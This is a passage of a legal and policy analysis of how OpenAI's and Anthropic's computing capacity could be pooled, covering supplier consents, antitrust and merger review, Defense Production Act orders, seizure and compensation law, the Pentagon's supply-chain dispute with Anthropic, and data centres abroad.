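Publicly known deals link the two labs to at least 17 direct suppliers: nine cloud companies, three chip lessors and five landlords. Many of these deals also involve lenders and guarantors. The table assumes that the labs want to move all their compute to a joint company.

| Class | Main parties | What they would have to approve | What they could ask for |
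|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave for both labs; Oracle and TensorWave for OpenAI; SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda for Anthropic | A new customer, or use by another company | Guarantees from both labs, higher minimums, longer terms |
| Lessors | Broadcom, AI XPV Platform and the company created for the October financing | A new lessee for the TPUs | Continued liability for Anthropic, more cash as security |
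| Lenders | Investors in the June and October chip financings; Anthropic's banks; lenders to CoreWeave and Oracle's sites | Changes to leases or contracts that secure their loans | Higher interest, a fee, partial repayment |
| Guarantors | Broadcom for leased TPUs; Google for some data-centre rents | Extending a guarantee to cover the new lessee | A fee, shares, a lower limit on their exposure |
| Landlords | SB Energy for OpenAI; Fluidstack, TeraWulf, Riot Platforms and Theseus Infrastructure for Anthropic | A new tenant or operator in the building | A deposit, higher rent, a parent company's guarantee |

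CoreWeave appears on both sides because, besides its OpenAI contracts, it has a multi-year deal with Anthropic that Cape Fear Advisors says was reported at $6.8 billion. In August, Anthropic, Macquarie Asset Management and the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund GIC announced Theseus Infrastructure, a newer kind of landlord that will build and operate data centres and lease them to Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026). GIC and funds managed by Macquarie will own the platform, so a pool might need the agreement of an investor owned by a foreign government.

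The number of consents needed depends on how the labs pool their capacity. Anthropic might have to ask 14 of the 17 suppliers before subletting all its capacity to OpenAI, while OpenAI would have to ask seven before subletting all of its own to Anthropic. A common plan would require the fewest consents, perhaps none. Some contracts could require no consent, but suppliers' agreements with their own lenders could add several more.

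A single site can involve many of these parties. At Lake Mariner in New York State, AI XPV Platform would have to accept a new lessee for the TPUs, and Fluidstack and TeraWulf's subsidiaries would have to accept a new user of the buildings. Google and Broadcom would want to know what would happen to their guarantees. If only the landlords agreed, the joint company would have the right to use the halls but not the chips in them.

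Broadcom would probably be one of the hardest parties to satisfy. Reuters reports that in April 2026 Anthropic put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and that it may have to add more in some circumstances. Broadcom could demand a larger deposit before it accepted a different lessee. It could also reconsider its agreement to buy notes from Anthropic. The Business Times reports that Anthropic can borrow another $77 billion through convertible notes from Broadcom, Amazon and Google. If the loan terms allowed it, all three could threaten to withhold money as well as chips.

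Epoch AI notes that Broadcom's support covers the two senior layers of the June financing but not the junior layer, which pays 8.5% interest. The junior investors therefore depend more on Anthropic's rent and the value of the racks, and would have good reason to demand repayment or a guarantee from OpenAI before agreeing to a new lessee.

Anthropic's banks have less leverage than the suppliers of its computing power, because a running cluster is harder to replace than a credit line is to give up. If the banks behind its $15 billion credit line objected, Anthropic could probably cancel the line and repay anything it had borrowed, given how much cash it holds.

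The big cloud companies would have strong bargaining positions but also good reason to make a deal, since none would want to lose its share of the two labs' spending. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the roughly $2 trillion in contracted future revenue at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to a report in The Information summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. The cloud companies might also worry that a combined customer would demand lower prices, and ask for fixed prices or larger minimum commitments in exchange for their consent.

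Amazon might have its own reason to object to a pool that moved most training to Oracle or Microsoft. When the two companies signed their April deal, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", according to Hindustan Times. If the contract contains that promise, the move could break it. If the phrase was only publicity, Amazon would have to rely on the contract's minimum payment.

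### Merger review and the waiting period

Even if every supplier agreed, the labs would still have to deal with competition authorities. The main American merger law, section 7 of the Clayton Act, prohibits purchases of shares or assets that may substantially reduce competition. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must report large deals to the FTC and the Justice Department and normally wait 30 days before completing them. The minimum deal size for reporting is about $134 million in 2026. If either agency asks for more information, the wait continues until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied, and complying often takes many months.

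If one lab bought the other, that would clearly require a filing. A joint company probably would too, because contract rights can count as assets and both labs would own shares in the company. A common plan might not require a filing, but without one the labs would have no review to rely on if someone later challenged the plan.

The agencies' 2023 merger guidelines use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800, though the parties can try to rebut this. By the December 2025 estimates, OpenAI has 28.4% of the five leading labs' compute and Anthropic has 19.4%. A merger between them would raise the index by about 1,100 points, from roughly 2,200 to 3,300.

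That calculation depends heavily on how an authority defines the market. If the market included the equivalent of 16 million H100s that were running worldwide, the increase would be about 160 points. The result would then depend on how concentrated the rest of that market was. An authority would probably pay more attention to sales of AI models than to chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly for many business customers. A full merger would therefore face a serious challenge under either measure.

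The labs could argue that a merger would make AI safer, but they would need to show why less restrictive cooperation wouldn't work. They could also offer to keep selling their models separately and pool only research compute. That would preserve more competition for customers, though the pool's operator could still influence which lab's next model was better or arrived first.

Foreign authorities could also delay the deal. The European Commission has 25 working days for an initial review of a merger that meets its revenue thresholds and usually at least 90 more for an in-depth investigation. The companies cannot complete the deal during either review.

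Until the review ends, the labs must continue to act as separate competitors. Breaking this rule is called gun-jumping. In January 2025, three oil companies, XCL Resources, Verdun Oil and EP Energy, agreed to pay a record US penalty of $5.6 million for it. The FTC said that XCL and Verdun, which were buying EP Energy, had taken control of parts of its business early and stopped it from drilling new wells. A pool operator that halted one of Anthropic's training runs before clearance would face a similar risk.

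The labs could still plan how to combine their systems. But a detailed schedule of training runs shows when a competitor expects to launch a model, and the price of a compute contract shows much of what the model will cost to run. Companies usually give such information to a "clean team" of lawyers, consultants or staff with no role in pricing or product decisions. That team could calculate how many chips could be combined without telling either lab when the other planned a release.

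### When a safety agreement becomes a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree simply to limit output, courts normally treat the agreement as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. The competitors can face criminal charges, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

A common plan could easily fall into this category. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to train models above a certain size, they would be limiting a form of competition between them. If they agreed to take chips away from paying customers, they could also reduce supply and raise prices. An agreement to use the same safety test would carry much less legal risk, as long as each lab decided for itself what to do with the result.

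Good intentions are not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because it treated competition itself as the danger. The labs could try to distinguish their case by showing that their agreement improved the quality of their models or made a new product possible. A general agreement to slow down would be harder to defend.

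A genuine joint company would have a better defence. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court held that two oil companies did not automatically break the law when their lawful joint venture set prices for the petrol it sold. But in *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), it held that the league's teams could conspire through a joint company because they had separate economic interests. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be safer if their joint company did real research with shared money and risk than if it only announced how much each lab could train.

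This is a problem for labs that, like Anthropic, don't want to slow down alone. Each lab can decide to pause without consulting the others, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August and September, but the legal risk grows when one lab offers to pause in exchange for the same promise from a competitor.

Even an offer that nobody accepts can lead to an antitrust case. In 2006, the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, after its chief executive used an earnings call to propose terms to a competitor for ending a price war. A lab that publicly calls for a law to slow development runs much less legal risk, because American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government.

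### Proposed defences and exemptions

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers pause certain work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its options are voluntary pauses under public pressure, agreements between developers, a shared auditor and a legal requirement. The paper identifies antitrust law as an obstacle. Antitrust law would be a bigger obstacle to a direct agreement than to independent decisions based on the same published test.

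In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could probably offer help on its own initiative. But if the two labs negotiated an agreement to end competition between them, the charter would not protect them from the Sherman Act.

Existing law partly protects joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of a qualifying research venture against its harm to competition. If the labs report the venture within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can normally recover only its actual losses instead of three times that amount. A shared cluster for safety experiments could qualify. The act offers much less protection to labs that also want to agree on prices, product launches or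 how much they sell.

The Justice Department can also state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. A favourable letter would reassure the labs, but customers or state governments could still sue.

Labs now have less general guidance on these agreements. In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in early 2026 they asked for public comments on new guidance. Specific examples about AI testing and compute would help the labs more than general statements in support of safety, because the difficult question is whether they may agree to use their chips less or differently.

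Congress could write a narrow exemption from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. An exemption limited to sharing information about test results and dangerous incidents would leave most competition between labs intact. A compute pool would need a much broader exemption, because its operator's decisions would affect how much AI is available for customers to buy.

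### Government-sponsored agreements under section 708

The Defense Production Act of 1950 already provides broader protection. Section 708 lets the president, or an official with delegated authority, bring companies together in voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence. The companies then have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims over actions within the agreement's scope. Unlike many of the act's other powers, section 708 has no expiry date.

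To use it for a compute pool, the government would first have to find that conditions might directly threaten the national defence. The sponsoring official would consult the attorney general and the head of the FTC before talking to the companies. The government would normally announce the meetings and open them to interested parties, though it can close them to protect sensitive information.

The sponsor must then certify that the agreement is necessary, and the attorney general must find that no agreement with a smaller effect on competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. An approved agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it. Companies must keep records, and they lose the defence if a plaintiff shows that they acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

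The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its agreement on medical supplies took effect on 17 August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. The agreement allowed manufacturers and distributors to share information and coordinate deliveries of scarce products, including protective equipment, under FEMA's supervision. In early April, the Justice Department had given five medical distributors a business review letter so that they could work with the government before the agreement was ready.

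Shipping is a closer comparison for computing capacity. Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, which dates from the 1990s, American shipping companies promise to make part of their capacity available to the military in stages. The companies can plan together and combine their capacity, but they keep their ships, and the government pays for what it uses. Participants also get priority for some of the military's peacetime cargo, which gives them a reason to join.

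A compute agreement could copy this structure. The labs could promise a fixed share of their chips for government-approved safety tests, and a larger share in an emergency. The labs would remain the customers, and the government could pay for the capacity they gave up. Their cloud companies could join and agree in advance to waive any limits on outside use.

Section 708 would be harder to use for a long pause in AI development. The pandemic and shipping agreements helped the government obtain more supplies or transport. For an agreement to train fewer models, the government would have to show how training fewer helped the national defence, and why each lab couldn't cut back independently. It might make a persuasive case after a serious attack by an AI system, but the attorney general would still have to consider less restrictive options.

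The section also provides a limited defence against claims for breach of contract. It applies when the main cause of the breach was action taken under an approved agreement during an emergency. The company must still reduce the other side's losses as far as possible. If OpenAI ran an urgent safety test on chips that Anthropic was not allowed to sublet, Anthropic might use this defence against the supplier. The defence would be less useful for avoiding the minimum payments, because Anthropic doesn't breach its Amazon contract by using less capacity.

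The agreement would protect the labs only under American law, so European authorities could still investigate them. It also couldn't force anyone to take part. If Broadcom, a landlord or a group of lenders refused to change its contract, the labs would have to leave the affected capacity out of the pool, pay for consent, or ask the government to use its compulsory powers.

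## Pooling by government order: legal powers, limits and compensation

The US government could order a cloud company to serve a compute pool before its other customers, provided the pool's work counted as national defence. It has a plausible but contested power to make the company stop serving a particular lab. No current law clearly lets the government take over and run a commercial data centre, except perhaps in wartime.

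There is no public sign that the government plans to use any of these powers to pool the labs' compute. The closest official project is the Genesis Mission, which companies join by agreement. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to link the Energy Department's supercomputers with data and computing from private partners.

### Whether the Defense Production Act is in force

The most important law here is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which also allows the voluntary agreements under section 708. It is in force in late November 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. A stopgap funding law moved the expiry to that date from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law passed 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House.

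The act has lapsed at least twice in the last 40 years, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and the second from October to November 2025. During the first, which overlapped with the Gulf War, the government used narrower procurement laws to keep giving military orders priority.

*Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists four sections of the act that never expire, including the one that protects companies that obey an order.

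A longer extension is unlikely to pass quickly. An earlier extension of the act passed in the annual defence bill in December 2025, but this year's bill has stalled in the Senate, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Democrats will take over both chambers in January, which makes the bill's future more uncertain (The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026)). Another short extension seems more likely than a long lapse, since Congress has repeatedly passed short ones.

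A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031 but let the president use its compulsory powers only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. By mid-August, nobody had introduced a Senate version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

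### How priority and allocation orders work

Title I of the act contains the compulsory powers. A priority order is a purchase order with a rating that puts it ahead of the supplier's other work. Orders rated DO come before unrated orders, and orders rated DX, for the most urgent programmes, come before both.

Suppose the Defense Department hired a pool's operator and gave the contract a DX rating. The operator could pass the rating on to Amazon when ordering computing capacity, and Amazon could pass it on to its suppliers when ordering the parts it needed. Under the Commerce Department's rules, Amazon would normally have ten working days to accept or reject the order. Amazon couldn't charge the operator more than it charged for comparable work, but the operator would have to pay Amazon's usual price.

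A supplier may reject a rated order for a service it doesn't offer, or for something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. Cloud companies sell computing power, so they would have little basis for refusing. Meta could have a stronger basis, at least until it starts selling capacity.

An allocation order goes further, because the government decides how a supplier distributes what it has. Commerce's rules provide for three forms. A set-aside requires the supplier to reserve capacity for future rated orders. An allotment limits how much of a resource may go to a given use. A directive requires a company to take or avoid particular actions, such as stopping production or diverting a facility to another purpose. Commerce may use these orders only if priority orders would fail to meet defence needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy.

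To control the general civilian market for a material, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. The act's wording requires these findings only for controls on general distribution, though the Congressional Research Service describes them as a condition for any use of Title I. A rationing scheme for all AI chips would need the findings, but an order for 100,000 of Amazon's chips might not.

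Section 707 bars claims for damages over anything a company does, or fails to do, as a direct or indirect result of obeying an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If Amazon had to move chips from Anthropic to the pool, Anthropic could not recover damages from Amazon for the lost capacity. But section 707 wouldn't entitle Amazon to bill Anthropic for capacity it didn't deliver.

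In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied similar protection to late aircraft deliveries during the Vietnam War. Officials had asked the manufacturer to put military work first, often without formal orders, and the court held that these informal requests could also excuse the delays. Section 707 could give a company a defence, but it did not require the government to cover the company's costs. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse manufacturers of Agent Orange for settling lawsuits.

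### Three different demands on a cloud company

| Demand | Support in the act | Past practice | Strength of the government's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the pool first | Explicit power to issue priority orders | The military uses it routinely | Strong if the work is for national defence |
| Stop serving a lab | Allocation orders can restrict customers and uses | Wartime officials cut off a fuel dealer and closed gold mines | Plausible if another defence use needs the chips |
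| Hand over operation of the site | No explicit power since 1953 | Earlier seizures relied on other laws or failed in court | Weak without a new law |

The government's power to demand priority is well established. The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year. The government has also used the act to protect a private customer. In January 2001, it ordered natural-gas companies to keep supplying Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, even though they feared it would not pay.

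Priority orders can also hurt a supplier's other customers. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of its eye drug Tepezza because a contract manufacturer had to use its production slots for COVID-19 vaccines. Anthropic could lose rented chips to the pool in the same way.

The legal case for a pool depends partly on its purpose. The act's definition of national defence includes military programmes, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress has broadened the definition over the years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. A pool that tested whether models could attack power grids would probably fit, but one that only did general AI research would be harder to justify.

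A Supreme Court ruling from the Second World War gives some support to a demand to stop serving a lab. A wartime law with similar wording let the president allocate scarce materials, and in *Steuart v. Bowles* (1944) the Court upheld an order that barred a fuel dealer from receiving oil for resale after it had broken the rationing rules. The Court accepted the order as a way to keep scarce fuel from someone who would distribute it badly, but indicated that the government couldn't use allocation simply as a punishment.

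By that reasoning, the government could argue that Anthropic's chips would do more for national defence in the pool. It would have a weaker case if it wanted Amazon to leave the chips idle. Even the order that closed many American gold mines in 1942 was meant to free workers and equipment for other mining.

Lawyers who read the act broadly could use the same provisions to justify taking control of a data centre. Title I lets the president allocate "facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary, and these lawyers could argue that appointing a new operator is one such condition. Courts also tend to defer to presidents on national security, and Congress has kept renewing the act while administrations of both parties found new uses for it.

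The narrower reading seems stronger because the original act had a separate title for requisitioning property, which would have been largely unnecessary if the power to allocate facilities already covered requisitioning. Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents have turned a wartime law into a general economic tool. But much of that expansion has involved subsidies, which are weak evidence for a power to seize property.

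The administration's recent uses of the act also did not involve compulsion. In October 2026, Trump invoked it to offer financial incentives for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. For munitions, he used its section on voluntary agreements (CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*).

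### Emergency, export and procurement laws

After declaring an emergency over a serious foreign threat, the president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A broad reading could cover the property of OpenAI and Anthropic because both have foreign investors. But the act generally lets the president freeze property without taking ownership of it. He can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreign owners who took part in or supported the hostilities or attack.

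In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this law did not authorise tariffs. A president would have even more difficulty using it to run an American data centre, because the law mentions regulating imports but not running data centres.

Export controls are better suited to stopping sales to foreign customers. In August 2022, the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China. The controls still apply to many American chips after they leave the country, so the owner may need permission to resell them. But they mainly cover the movement of goods, software and technology, so they leave a gap when a foreign customer rents chips remotely. They also give the government little power over one American company renting chips to another within the United States.

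Supply-chain laws let agencies exclude risky products from government purchases, but not direct how a supplier uses its other machines. Under separate rules, the Commerce Department can ban technology linked to foreign adversaries, as it did in 2024 when it banned new sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. Those rules require a connection to a country such as Russia or China, so they would rarely apply to the labs' main suppliers.

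The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president a more drastic power, to close or take control of facilities for wire communication during war or a threat of war. Interpreted broadly, this might cover a data centre's fibre connections, which would let the government cut the site off from outside users. It would be much harder to interpret the law as covering the chips, since their main function is computation.

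### What the steel seizure case rules out

In April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not seize the mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion set out the approach that courts still use. A president has the most power when Congress has authorised an action, and the least when he acts against its expressed or implied will. If Congress has been silent, his power depends more on the circumstances. A president who took over Amazon's data centres by executive order alone would probably be acting with the least power, because Congress once gave presidents the authority to requisition property and then let it expire.

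Two other laws do allow seizures. The Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. The other law lets him take over factories whose owners refuse military orders in wartime or when war is imminent, and a president might cite the 2026 conflict with Iran to meet that condition. But both laws concern the production of articles or materials, so he would have to show that renting out computing power counts as such production. The company would also have to refuse an order first, so Amazon could prevent a takeover by complying.

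Chief Justice Fred Vinson made a serious case for broad presidential power in his *Youngstown* dissent, arguing that a president must be able to act in an emergency while Congress decides what to do. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld President Carter's and President Reagan's handling of Iranian assets and legal claims, partly because Congress had long accepted similar agreements. If the government seized a rented cluster because an AI system was using it to attack hospitals, a judge might hesitate to order the government out immediately. Such an emergency would justify a short shutdown much better than permanent control of the labs' compute.

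Congress could remove most of this uncertainty. During the First World War, it authorised the president to take over transport systems, and the government ran the railways from December 1917 to March 1920. A 1918 law guaranteed the railway companies payments based on their average operating income over the previous three years. After the Second World War, Congress went further and gave the government ownership of nearly all material for nuclear weapons.

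A law for compute could name the operator, suspend resale limits in cloud contracts and specify who must keep paying. It could also require a lab to hand over the software and passwords that a new operator would need. Congress would still have to respect the right to compensation.

### How much the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. This requirement covers chips as well as buildings. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for taking farmers' raisins.

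The duty to compensate also covers temporary use. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the government had temporarily taken over a warehouse that General Motors rented on a long lease. The Court held that the government owed the company what a temporary occupant would pay to rent the space from a long-term tenant, which could be much more than a prorated share of the long-term rent. A court could also consider the company's cost of moving out, as far as it would affect that price.

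The distinction would matter for compute because short rentals cost more than long ones. The $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in May gives a rough price. Epoch AI's counts imply that Anthropic received about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which works out to about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, though rounding in the counts could put the true price anywhere from about $4 to $9. For a long contract, $2 an hour is a reasonable assumption.

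At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.93 million H100-equivalents. The table shows what renting that many would cost.

| Price per H100-equivalent hour | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|
| $2, assumed long-term price | $13 billion | $51 billion |
| $5.70, implied by the SpaceX deal | $36 billion | $146 billion |

As a check on the table, OpenAI's expected spending of $50 billion for 2026 and Anthropic's $9.9 billion for the third quarter together work out to roughly $22 billion for 90 days. Both labs have added a lot of capacity since December, so at the same hourly prices their current fleets would cost more than the table indicates.

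A court might not base compensation on the highest market price. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case over a tugboat the government took during the war, the Supreme Court excluded the increase in value caused by the government's urgent demand for tugs. If news of a takeover doubled rental prices for computing power, the owners might not be entitled to the increase.

The government could owe more than rent if it took over a working business. The Army used a laundry in Omaha for more than three years during and after World War II. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the owner's compensation had to consider the value of lost customer relationships as well as rent. A cloud company could make a similar claim if a takeover drove away its customers.

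For a priority order, the government or its contractor would pay the normal price from the start, so it would need a budget. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for DPA activities in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service, much of it for minerals, chemicals and munitions. Renting both labs' compute for a year would cost far more than that.

### Payment when the owner, lender and tenant differ

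The lab that loses the compute might receive nothing. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost a very profitable contract to buy steel at a low price when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court denied the company compensation because the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract.

A lab with an ordinary cloud contract would be in a similar position if the government requisitioned the provider's capacity. A lab that leased specific machines could have a stronger claim to compensation, since a lease is normally a property interest. *International Paper v. United States* (1931) also supports a claim by a tenant with a right to a particular resource. The government had requisitioned power at Niagara Falls, cutting off water that the company was entitled to use, and the Court awarded compensation.

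Compensation also depends on the form of the order. In *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States* (1924), the government took over a contract to build a ship as well as the ship, and owed the original customer for the contract's value. Anthropic would therefore have a stronger claim if the government took over its contract with Amazon than if the government took only Amazon's chips.

If the government took 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, their use would be worth about $1.23 billion at $5.70 an hour each. If the lab's contract price was $2 an hour, the lab would have paid the owner $432 million for the same period.

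| What the government takes | Likely payment to the owner | Likely payment to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Machines on a longer equipment lease | Continues to receive $432 million in rent from the lab | $1.23 billion, from which it pays the rent |
| Capacity under a cloud contract | Up to $1.23 billion | Possibly nothing |
| The cloud contract itself | $432 million under the contract | About $800 million for the value above the contract price |

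If the government took an equipment lease for its whole remaining term, the lab would no longer have to pay the equipment's owner, so it would normally receive only the lease's value above the rent still due. The building's owner could have a separate claim if the government also occupied the data hall.

Lenders normally recover their money through the owner. But in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate suppliers when it took unfinished boats and made the suppliers' liens on them unenforceable. The investors in Anthropic's leased TPUs could make a similar claim if a takeover destroyed their security, though they couldn't collect the full value of the chips on top of a full payment to the owner.

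Owners can sue for compensation after a taking, but the case may last years. If the rent stopped in the meantime, the special-purpose company that owned the chips might miss a loan payment. That could lead to a default and claims under Broadcom's guarantee, even if the government eventually paid in full with interest.

The government might owe nothing for an order that only stopped work. The owners of the gold mines that closed in 1942 sought compensation, but the Supreme Court rejected their claim in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), partly because the government had not occupied or used the mines. A ban on certain training runs would resemble the mine closures more than the warehouse case. The lab could argue that the ban destroyed too much of its property's value, but such claims rarely succeed.

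### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government came close to testing some of these powers in 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic said in a later court petition that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports.

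In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to use the DPA to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms or to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

Hegseth chose the designation instead of a DPA order, so no court has decided whether the DPA could have compelled Anthropic to comply. An order for the existing version of Claude would have been fairly ordinary, though the two sides could still have disagreed about its terms of use. An order to retrain Claude without the restrictions would have required a product that Anthropic didn't sell, which is a recognised reason to reject a rated order.

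On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth's announcement also barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the announcement would have forced them to choose between the military and Anthropic, which now owes them at least $276.2 billion under long-term contracts. Anthropic could have lost most of its compute without the government seizing any chips.

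The formal order on 3 March was much narrower. It gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and banned contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The cloud companies could keep renting chips to Anthropic and selling Claude to other customers, and all three said they would continue to offer it outside defence work. The two laws Hegseth used cover government procurement, so they gave him no clear authority for the wider boycott.

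Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with different results. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation based on the Pentagon's own procurement statute. That law requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and a supplier openly enforcing its terms didn't fit that description. The judge also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to The Vanguard USA.

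On 25 September, the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

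The majority had a textual basis for focusing on conduct, since the definition covers any person and doesn't expressly require a bad motive for every kind of manipulation. Anthropic's narrower reading is also persuasive, because the reference to manipulation follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests hidden or hostile interference. Almost every software company limits what its product can do, so the majority's interpretation could apply to many companies besides Anthropic.

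On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it would expose companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted a rehearing because the full court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, but they show that the September decision may not be final.

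For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government or give the Pentagon any right to direct Anthropic's compute.

The case matters more as an example of indirect pressure. The law the D.C. Circuit interpreted also covers cloud services, so the Pentagon could try to exclude a cloud company whose built-in restrictions it disliked. A company with large defence contracts might cooperate with a pool to avoid that risk, even if no law required it to.

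### Sites abroad and foreign owners

A foreign owner of an American data centre must follow American law. The government could therefore send a priority order to SB Energy's planned campus in Ohio or to the data centres of Theseus Infrastructure, which the Singaporean fund GIC partly owns. The government would also have to pay foreign owners for property it took. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protected a Russian company whose shipbuilding contracts the government had requisitioned.

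Foreign owners may also have treaty rights. The US free-trade agreement with Singapore lets investors bring certain expropriation claims to international arbitration. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review foreign investments for security risks, and the president can block a deal or force an investor to sell. A forced sale could remove a foreign owner from a site but wouldn't by itself make the pool the site's new operator.

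The government has much less power over a data centre abroad. The Commerce Department's priority rules don't oblige foreign suppliers to accept rated orders. The Pentagon has non-binding arrangements with more than a dozen friendly governments, including Britain and Japan, to help with urgent orders. An American court could order a US company such as Oracle to act on equipment it controls overseas, although the DPA doesn't clearly give the government such a power.

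Control of Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for OpenAI, would be split between the US and Emirati governments. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate a one-gigawatt cluster there. The US government could attach conditions to the export licences for the chips or refuse to license more. It could also put pressure on OpenAI and Oracle, which are both US companies. But the Emirati authorities control the land, the electricity and access to the buildings, so they could keep the machines running or shut them down whatever the US government wanted.

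Host states have resisted American orders before. In 1965, the US Treasury told the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. A French court appointed a temporary administrator, who completed the contract. In 1982, Britain and France told companies to ignore American restrictions on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and President Reagan lifted the restrictions later that year.

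A host state could also take control of a data centre for its own reasons. In September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China then restricted exports of Nexperia's chips, which disrupted car production, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. A country that took control of an American company's data centre could face similar retaliation, such as a halt to new chips, spare parts or software updates.

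An international body that wanted to operate sites in several countries would need separate commitments.

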